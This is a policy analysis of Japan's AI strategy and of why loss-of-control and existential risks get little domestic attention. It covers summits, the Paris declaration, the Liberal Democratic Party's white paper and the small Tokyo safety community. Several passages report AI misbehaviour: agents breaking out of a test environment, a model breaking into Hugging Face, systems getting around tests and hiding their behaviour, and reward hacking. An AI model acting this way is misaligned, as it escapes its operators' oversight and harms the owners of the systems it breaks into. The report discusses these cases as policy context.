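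According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), Japan will declare that it aims to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The documents are to call for less reliance on other countries' AI and heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Japan is also to seek a technological advantage that makes it indispensable to other countries.

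The danger in these plans is that Japan has too little AI of its own. The outline came sixteen days after Takaichi called loss of control a security challenge, but the goals Jiji reports all concern capability and supply. Other parts of the revision may still cover loss of control, since it fits more naturally in the sections on defence or cybersecurity than in those on the economy.

The two concerns do overlap in physical AI. A chatbot that fails to stop when instructed can be a nuisance, but a vehicle or factory robot that fails to stop can kill someone. A state that invests heavily in robots therefore has an industrial reason to fund research on reliable shutdown, whatever its officials think of more distant dangers.

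### The summit Japan wants to host

At a meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters in December 2025, Takaichi ordered her officials to work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible. Government representatives and researchers from around the world would discuss AI's risks, among other subjects, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She also told the meeting that AI would "dictate our national power" and that it was time to "launch a counteroffensive" with the private sector.

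Takaichi gathered support for the summit through the year. Macron welcomed the plan in the April statement, and Onishi mentioned it at the UN forum. On 9 November Takaichi raised it again, still aiming to hold the summit "at an early date", and linked it to an evolved version of the "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's policy of working with other countries in the region to uphold open trade and the rule of law.

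A host influences what a summit covers. Britain used the Bletchley summit to get governments as far apart as the United States and China to recognise AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Japan had a similar chance as chair of the G7 in 2023, but there is no good evidence that it proposed including any of the grave risks listed in the Hiroshima code. Japan's summit would show whether Takaichi meant her November remark as an opening position or as a courtesy to Macron.

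Japan may also face competition for the role. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported. A Japanese summit before then could prepare part of the agreement, such as the definition of a reportable control incident.

### Does signing abroad change duties at home?

Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration is a treaty, so a signature does not by itself bind a company in Japan. The table applies the five questions to both, for loss of control only, and compares them with the situation in Japan in early December 2026.

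| Question | September call | Paris declaration | Japan's own rules and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the drafters name the risk? | Yes: AI must remain under human control | Yes, as "loss of control" | Not in the Basic Plan; a clause on controllability in the business guidelines |
| Do they describe its mechanism? | By example: systems that get around tests and break into others | In a phrase: autonomy and misalignment | No |
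| Do they attach a measure? | Testing before release, independent evaluation, possible institution | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, incident sharing | General controls and guardrails, with no stated failure to prevent |
| Does some body get staff or money? | No | No | Japan AISI is growing, but none of the 13 posts planned in April is specifically for this |
| Does any duty fall on developers? | A request for mandatory testing | Promises by the companies that signed | A duty to cooperate with government, without penalty |

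The Paris commitments could reach Japanese companies in several ways. One is Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act, under which the government writes guidelines in line with international norms. The ministries added the Hiroshima code to their business guidelines about six months after the G7 leaders issued it. If officials treated the Paris declaration the same way, they could ask developers for shutdown mechanisms in a new version of the guidelines in 2027, though compliance would still be voluntary.

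The government could move faster with Japan AISI, because it needs no new law to add tests for deception or escape from a closed environment to the institute's plans. A common evaluation framework would save the institute much of the design work, but the institute would still need engineers who can run the tests, as well as access to models that foreign companies own.

Other parts of the declaration have little effect until Japan makes its own rules. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Japan has no binding standards for frontier models, so companies currently have nothing to comply with, although the government could recognise another country's standards.

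The promise to whistleblowers has a similar gap. Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report offences under a list of laws, and the AI Promotion Act creates no offences. An engineer at a Japanese laboratory who warned officials that a model was hiding its behaviour might therefore get no protection from the Whistleblower Protection Act unless some other law had been broken.

If OpenAI and Anthropic build the shutdown mechanisms they promised into their operations, users in Japan and every other country where people use their models will benefit, whether or not that country's government signed. Google and Meta made no such promise, so their users in every country lack that assurance.

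Two days after the Paris meeting, a Cabinet Office working group proposed a revision of the AI law. This revision is the change most likely to create a duty. The group must have done most of the work before Takaichi spoke, so the proposal is not evidence that her statement had an effect. The group's later outline covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism.

A definition based on misuse would still cover many of the models that matter for loss of control, because a model needs the same hacking skill to break out of a test environment. A provider can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests and checking who its customers are, but neither step restrains an agent that starts an attack without being asked. The law would therefore also need to require monitoring and shutdown.

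## Why existential-risk arguments have had little domestic traction

The duties that a Cabinet Office working group proposed in November 2026 cover AI that people could misuse, but not AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Japanese governments have made much the same distinction since 2019. Human extinction comes up even less often than loss of control. People who follow Japanese AI policy usually attribute this to some combination of an ageing country's need for AI, the lack of a Japanese frontier developer, sceptical advisers, a tiny safety community, a culture fond of robots and the language barrier. Most of these explanations account for part of the record, but several also predict things that did not happen.

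### A quiet subject

Takahashi (2024), who heads the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit group of Japanese researchers, told a conference forum that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. Koskinen's August 2026 essay, *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, called AI risks, especially existential ones, almost unheard of among politicians and the public. Takahashi and Koskinen both run groups that want more attention and money, so they have a reason to stress neglect, but records written by others support their claims.

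The Diet committees that approved the AI Promotion Act in 2025 left AGI out of their resolutions, and members' questions covered harms that voters already knew about. On 27 May 2025, Komeito's Toshiko Takeya asked whether the bill could help prevent AI-generated child pornography. According to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, an unofficial guide to the Diet record, the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that existing criminal laws would apply and that officials could investigate the harder cases under Article 16. He could not have given a similar answer about uncontrollable AI, because the government's own study group had found no law he could cite.

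The ruling party's hearings show a similar balance. An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists 26 agenda items that the party's digital headquarters and AI subcommittee took up between October 2025 and April 2026. One was on AGI, titled "Arrival of the AGI era and Japan's possibilities". Two were on strengthening Japan AISI, and two were on stablecoins, which the subcommittee also covers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appeared in October 2025 to discuss responsible AI and his company's plans for the Japanese market.

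The lack of attention to existential risk in Japan was partly a worldwide trend. The Japan Times (2025) argued that, since the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, "accelerationists" had largely drowned out the people who worried. The Paris summit of February 2025 supported this view. Assuming that British and American legislators were widely alarmed would therefore exaggerate how different Japan was, at least before the summer of 2026. A full account must explain why Japanese officials who had written about uncontrollable AI in 2016 stopped doing so, and why the subject then had few domestic advocates to revive it.

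### AI as a remedy for decline

The first Basic Plan begins with Japan's economic lag, and the ruling party treats demographic decline almost as an asset. Its subcommittee wrote in the white paper that ageing, labour shortages and worn-out infrastructure make Japan the country that will benefit most from automation. Officials have used the same reasoning to urge companies on. The World Economic Forum (2024) quoted Takuya Watanabe, a director-general at the economy ministry, as saying that Japanese businesses had traditionally been averse to risk but that the economic situation "demands bold steps".

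If a care home cannot find staff, its managers can already see the harm from delaying AI adoption, whereas the benefit of the delay is a smaller chance of an accident that may never happen. In a discussion published in the Japan Economic Foundation's *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024), Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI, said more generally that not using AI might itself be a risk, because a company that held back out of fear would fall behind its competitors.

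The demographic explanation fits well with what the Cabinet Office did between 2017 and 2019, when it put ageing first and dropped controllability. But it fits other dates badly. For example, Japan's population was already falling in 2016, when the communications ministry proposed controllability as a principle.

South Korea is harder to explain by demographics and industry enthusiasm for AI. Its birth rate is lower than Japan's and its industry is at least as keen on AI, yet two South Korean companies made the Seoul commitments on frontier risk in 2024, when no Japanese company did. Every six months, the South Korean safety institute also tests the performance and safety of every model in a government competition for domestic developers, according to a statement quoted in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, an August 2026 essay by an engineer in Tokyo.

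Fear of falling behind is an odd reason for Japan to ignore frontier risk, because a country that trails the leaders would gain time to catch up if they slowed down. Japan would also lose something, since it wants the newest foreign models for its offices and cyber defence, but it has much less to lose from a slower frontier than the United States or China. Japan's decline explains why its plans put adoption first, but not why they leave out frontier risk.

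### Somebody else's models

Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the AI Strategy Council, said at the foundation's 2024 discussion that Japan was "completely behind the rest of the world" in digital technology. He recommended that it act like a player who is losing a game, making the best available moves and waiting for an opening. A country in that position may reasonably see controlling frontier models as a job for the countries that build them.

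Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University sees this attitude even in proposals for regulation. In February 2024 a Liberal Democratic Party team outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study partly funded by the Japanese government, Ichikawa interprets the bill mainly as a way to protect Japan from accusations of having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

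Yet the government has acted on other AI dangers that originate abroad. Within months of the appearance of Claude Mythos, an American model, the Cabinet had given twelve ministries and agencies work on AI-enabled hacking. The banks and power companies that a hacker would attack are in Japan, and ministries know how to instruct them. Loss of control has no such obvious set of organizations for ministries to instruct, at least until an escaped system reaches a Japanese network.

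Other countries without a leading developer have also said more than Japan about catastrophic AI risk. Finland's president published the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, and Singapore signed it. In the Philippines, according to the Tokyo engineer, a legislative researcher who had taken a course with a local safety group put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, through a House measure on safety standards. Filipino safety researchers have since advised a House working group on an AI law.

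Japan is an investor in frontier AI as well as a customer, and few countries have as much private money in one frontier developer. SoftBank's funds have put nearly 65 billion dollars into OpenAI, according to *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Japan's lack of a frontier laboratory probably matters mainly because it leaves the country with few insiders who could warn about the technology. Much of the alarm in other countries comes from such insiders, including researchers who resign from American companies and publicly explain why. Japanese journalists and Diet committees that want this kind of testimony have to look abroad.

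### What the advisers have said

Matsuo has known existential-risk arguments for a decade. *人工知能と倫理* (2016), an article on AI and ethics by Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues for Japan's AI society, lists the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the bodies debating the subject abroad. It also notes that the society set up its own ethics committee in 2014. A Cabinet Office panel on AI and society received the article as reference material.

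At the 2024 discussion, the moderator asked the speakers to begin with the technological singularity. Matsuo said this was not necessarily a good idea because the discussion would wander, and turned instead to the industries in which current AI could raise productivity. On risks, he spoke of training data, guardrails and output that could lead to danger or discrimination. He expected AI to spread through society over five, ten or twenty years, with several more major breakthroughs on the way.

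The other two speakers took similar positions. Murakami accepted that there was a risk of a singularity but thought AI had more advantages than disadvantages for companies at the time. She added that people most fear what they do not understand and tend to overestimate it. Chizuru Suga of the economy ministry compared worries about AI to old fears that printing would ruin human memory. The comparison is weak for loss of control, because a printing press does not adopt goals or resist being switched off.

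A year later, in *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense*, an essay for SoftBank's annual report, Matsuo praised the AI Promotion Act for treating risk management as a path to innovation. SoftBank's goal is ASI, or artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Matsuo's example of a risk was the spread of misinformation.

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank since 2019, according to the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*. The directorship is not needed to explain his position in 2024, which was close to those of Suga and Murakami, neither of whom was on the board. Critics could still fairly ask whether the government's chief AI adviser should also be a director of a company with so much at stake.

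Other academics have framed the subject in much the same way. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, published in the communications ministry's journal, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University examines what he calls theories of the AI threat. His summary lists biased data, lost jobs, the use of AI to recreate dead performers, and autonomous weapons, then turns to how people and AI can live together.

In the remarks above, these advisers postpone the risk rather than deny it. The effect on a government document is much the same, because a subject left for later gets no staff now. Postponement is defensible if warning signs arrive slowly. Matsuo gave his timetable of five to twenty years in April 2024, and AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. He is the Japanese member of the UN panel that treated the incident as a real case of misalignment, so his name is now attached to a much more urgent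 account than the one he gave in 2024.

The study group that Matsuo chaired included a row on uncontrollable AGI in its table of risks, so the advisers did not exclude the subject entirely.

### A community the size of a seminar

AI Safety Tokyo, the best-known local group, began in January 2023. Its founder paid for the first year himself, according to his application on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. In a later progress report on Manifund, the group said 100 people had spent at least two hours in its discussions since it began. It had 13 regular members, and about seven people came to each seminar. Most were mid-career professionals, which is unusual for such a group. The founder moved back to Britain in late 2024, and volunteers took over.

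Those figures understate the group's reach. With Noeon Research, a Tokyo laboratory, it organised international conferences in 2024 and 2025 that brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Oxford and from the University of Tokyo, Nihon University, the Shibaura Institute of Technology and two national research institutes. The conference moved to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen, now the group's volunteer director, says it moved because Tokyo lacked a funded community that could have kept it there.

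ALIGN is the more academic of the two. Its leading members include Takahashi, of the research institute RIKEN and Keio University, and Ryota Kanai, the head of the neuroscience and AI company Araya, according to slides by Hayashi (2025). In August 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also listed Takahashi as a member of its study group on AI governance, alongside staff of Fujitsu, SoftBank, Google and Amazon and an officer of a housewives' federation.

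Koskinen spent about 120 hours collecting financial figures from Japanese safety organisations and independent researchers. He estimates that with another $2.1 million they could hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027, though he discloses that he is asking for the funds himself. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications during the year, and only tiny ones for event venues succeeded. He knows of about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for six months, found no money and left the field.

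The funding gap that Koskinen describes is less than 4% of the roughly 56 million dollars that Japan AISI received in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. But the institute makes no grants. The state pays for outside research on AI safety through commissioned projects and computing subsidies, which suit companies and consortia better than a volunteer group without an accountant.

The Tokyo engineer disagrees with Koskinen about the remedy. His company is building an evaluation environment for frontier models under contract with Japan AISI and the Cabinet Office, and he thinks money would change little until Japan chooses a speciality. Singapore has attracted specialists by concentrating on verifying AI systems. He asks why a talented researcher would move to Tokyo without knowing which problems the Japanese government wants to solve, and complains that nobody from Japan AISI joins the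 panels at the main international safety events.

AI Safety Tokyo's progress report gives some support to both. The group wrote that it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, but added that money buys time.

The community's small size is both a cause and a result of the neglect of existential risk. A larger community would have produced more briefings, witnesses and Japanese texts, and Koskinen finds that many decision-makers are willing to learn. But the community is small partly because nobody in government asked for its work. The Philippine case suggests that where researchers work matters more than how many there are, since one researcher inside a legislature was enough to put the subject on record.

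### Friendly robots and a pessimistic public

The most popular explanation abroad is cultural. In Western stories, artificial servants tend to turn on their makers, while Japan grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, who help people. Animist tradition, in which objects can have spirits, is also supposed to make thinking machines seem less alien. *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?*, a 2022 post on the blog New Savanna, answers "not the Japanese" and cites Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988), which describes Shinto ceremonies from the early days of industrial robots.

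Ichikawa distinguishes two kinds of AI risk. Real social risks, such as unsafe products and violated rights, come with any new technology. Anxiety about AGI is specific to AI and can lead a society to regulate development as a precaution. According to Ichikawa, Japan does not share the West's anxiety, a difference researchers attribute to religion and to popular stories about people and machines. In this account, the Japanese are therefore relatively optimistic about AI, perhaps like people in China and India, and their government can rely on soft law.

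The available survey data contradict two predictions of that account. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, which draws on a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos and on Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, reports that Japanese respondents were pessimistic about AI on several measures. They resembled respondents in several Western countries and differed sharply from the more optimistic ones elsewhere in Asia. They had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society, though slightly more than in 2022. Most Japanese respondents to KPMG's survey also thought AI needed regulation.

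These figures provide little evidence about fears of extinction or loss of control. Ipsos asked about AI in everyday life, so its results cannot be used to rank Japan against Britain, the United States or South Korea on those fears. People may also be pessimistic about AI because they expect it to be useless, not because they think it is dangerous. Ichikawa also describes the Japanese public as simply less interested in AI ethics and governance, and a lack of interest fits the surveys better than affection for robots does.

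The timing also counts against the cultural argument. Astro Boy was just as popular in 2016, when newspapers and researchers were already discussing public fear of runaway AI. If the culture stayed the same while official concern fell and then revived, something else must have caused those changes. People also use Japanese culture to support opposite conclusions. Watanabe called the country's businesses averse to risk, while Koskinen thinks Japan's caution with technology could make the country easier to win over to AI safety than most Western countries.

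Culture may still affect how Japanese speakers talk about the danger. Asia News Network's *SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026) reported that Matsuo and the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro spoke in April 2026 at a Tokyo technology event where experts discussed the coexistence of AI and humans. Safety advocates use similar language. In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network opened an "Intelligence Symbiosis" chapter, based on a manifesto whose author hopes that people and AIs will protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. Evidently, people can believe in coexistence and still think about catastrophe.

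### Translation

The main texts reached Japanese readers late. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English in 2014 and in Japanese in 2017. According to *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, ALIGN's researchers began discussing existential risk online mainly in Japanese only after 2023. One of the fuller Japanese introductions to the subject, *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* (2024), was written by an X user, bioshok3, rather than by a university or ministry. Koskinen says politicians who want to learn more still cannot find enough to read in Japanese.

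The delay in translating Bostrom's book into Japanese does not explain what officials did. Communications ministry staff were already citing the book in December 2016, before the translation existed, and the Cabinet Office dropped controllability after the translation appeared. Matsuo and Nishida's 2016 article had also named the main organisations for Japanese readers.

Machine translation has since removed much of the language barrier. Murakami observed in 2024 that young Japanese people no longer feared reading English, because software could translate it. By September 2026 even the debate over AI companies' motives reached Japan within the month. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review published a reply to readers' questions about extinction, *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), and an article on why rival companies had suddenly agreed that AI should slow down, *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*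 (2026). Language no longer keeps the arguments out of Japan, though it still limits who can take part in the discussion abroad.

### White Paper 2.0 and the autumn of 2026

The clearest exception to the lack of domestic discussion came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. On 17 March 2026 its AI subcommittee heard Shane Legg and Shane Gu of Google DeepMind speak about the arrival of AGI.

In the white paper that followed in May, the subcommittee's members used Legg's forecast mainly to argue for faster adoption. Near the end, however, they made a request that no Cabinet document contains. They wrote that, as technology moves towards AGI, the communications ministry should lead talks among countries on when to audit "particularly powerful models that could pose threats to society" and how to contain such models if they become a threat.

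The subcommittee named a threat, a measure and a responsible ministry, which is more than the Cabinet did for loss of control. But the subcommittee did not describe how a model might come to threaten society, or what containing one would involve once it was running on thousands of computers. The instruction was to lead a discussion, and it came without staff or money.

The members were bolder about domestic law. Japan usually drafts a law only after a serious accident has shown the need for one, and the members wrote that this practice "must be fundamentally reconsidered" because AI moves too fast. They asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that act in bad faith and ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, and to keep examining whether operators of especially important AI should report on their safety arrangements. Six months later, the Cabinet Office's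 working group proposed duties of both kinds.

The proposal on AGI made less progress. When Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker who led the work on the white paper, discussed it with the newspaper Sankei in June, the main theme was national autonomy in AI, according to News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*. That theme became a goal of the second Basic Plan in July, but the plan did not include AGI or containment.

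Events abroad then drew more attention to these risks than any white paper had. According to the Tokyo engineer, a major Japanese newspaper put OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face on its front page the next day. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, shared the news on X. J-CAST News reported in *AIは「人類の制御を超えて暴走しかねない」* (2026) that Yamazoe wrote that AI could run wild beyond human control and called for talks on international regulation.

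The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, followed the subject closely. *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (2026) reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and predicted that superintelligence would bring human extinction by the end of the decade. On 1 October the paper's editorial, *ＡＩと人類の未来* (2026), called an international agreement urgent. The party also put its concerns about AI development to the government in a formal request. When Yamazoe returned to AI in committee on 1 December, he demanded that the government stop introducing AI for command and control in the Self-Defense Forces and lead on international rules, according to Akahata's *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026). The Communists link the danger from AI to their older opposition to military power. That gives them a reason to keep raising it, but it may also make it easier for the government to dismiss as a pacifist cause.

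Commercial television covered these risks in more depth than one might expect. In TV Asahi's *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026), its New York bureau chief reported Amodei's warning that within a year AI might be able to take over the whole internet. The bureau chief explained how AI systems that improve other AI systems could outrun human supervision, described the race that keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and called for a slowdown to buy time. In October a discussion on the TBS network covered similar ground. According to News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety*, Yoichi Onishi of TBS explained misaligned goals by saying that a person told to finish a marathon first will train harder, but an AI might take a taxi. This is an example of reward hacking, which the communications ministry's staff had described in 2016.

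Even SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, who has promoted superintelligence for years, warned in Kyoto on 4 October that it could become "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*). According to Wallstreetcn, he said that countries no longer had room to confront one another, because powerful AI models threatened them more than their own quarrels did. The title's phrase "in the wrong hands" describes misuse, not loss of human control over AI. At the same event, Japan joined a US-led initiative of 17 countries to speed up science with AI.

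The ruling party also focused on misuse. Its renamed AI headquarters held its first meeting on 13 October and heard Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark speak about cyberattacks that use AI, according to 日本時事新聞. The chairman, Takuya Hirai, thought it extremely likely that recent attacks had used AI. When Prime Minister Takaichi spoke of loss of control on 9 November, the phrase had been in the Japanese media for two months.

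Nearly all of this began abroad, with an American accident, American resignations and a UN official. It shows that the subject can get attention in Japan quickly when there is news, which counts against the cultural and linguistic explanations. It is unclear whether that attention will last without a domestic body responsible for maintaining it.

### Sound priorities, or a gap?

One defence of Japan's priorities starts from Ichikawa's distinction between social and existential risks. Social risks from AI are hurting people now, and ministries know how to reduce them. An official can show results after a year's work on deepfakes or copyright, but probably not after a year on extinction risk, because overseas companies own the models in question. Ichikawa adds that precautionary rules are hard to pass in the Japanese legal system and hard to change afterwards.

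Japanese readers can also find sceptical arguments from abroad in translation. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two American critics of the AI industry, argue that poor security caused the summer's break-ins and that talk of a rogue model lets a company blame its product. The MIT Technology Review article on the slowdown similarly suggests that the model behind the hacking was defective because of failed training, rather than too clever.

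Even if both are right about the company's failings, the case for concern is no weaker. A model that develops an unintended goal in training and then breaks into other people's computers is misaligned, however foolish its developer was. The UN panel counted the environment in which the agents ran as only one of the causes. Japan would have to deal with such a system whether or not it was highly intelligent.

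The Liberal Democratic subcommittee makes the better argument for a gap. If Japan cannot wait for a serious accident before it writes laws on AI, the same reasoning applies to loss of control, where an accident may be hard to reverse. The subcommittee also pointed to a weakness in the national strategy. Japan wants to lead in robots and specialised industrial AI, but these will depend on underlying models whose safety somebody has to check. The safety of a Japanese care robot that runs on a foreign model is therefore partly a frontier-safety problem, even if Japan never builds a frontier model.

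On the available figures, Japan could work on loss of control without taking much away from copyright, jobs or care homes. Koskinen's whole community wants 2.1 million dollars, and Japan AISI could assign a few of its planned 60 staff to test for deception and escape. Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money, because engineers who can run those tests take years to train and Japan is losing some of the few it has attracted.
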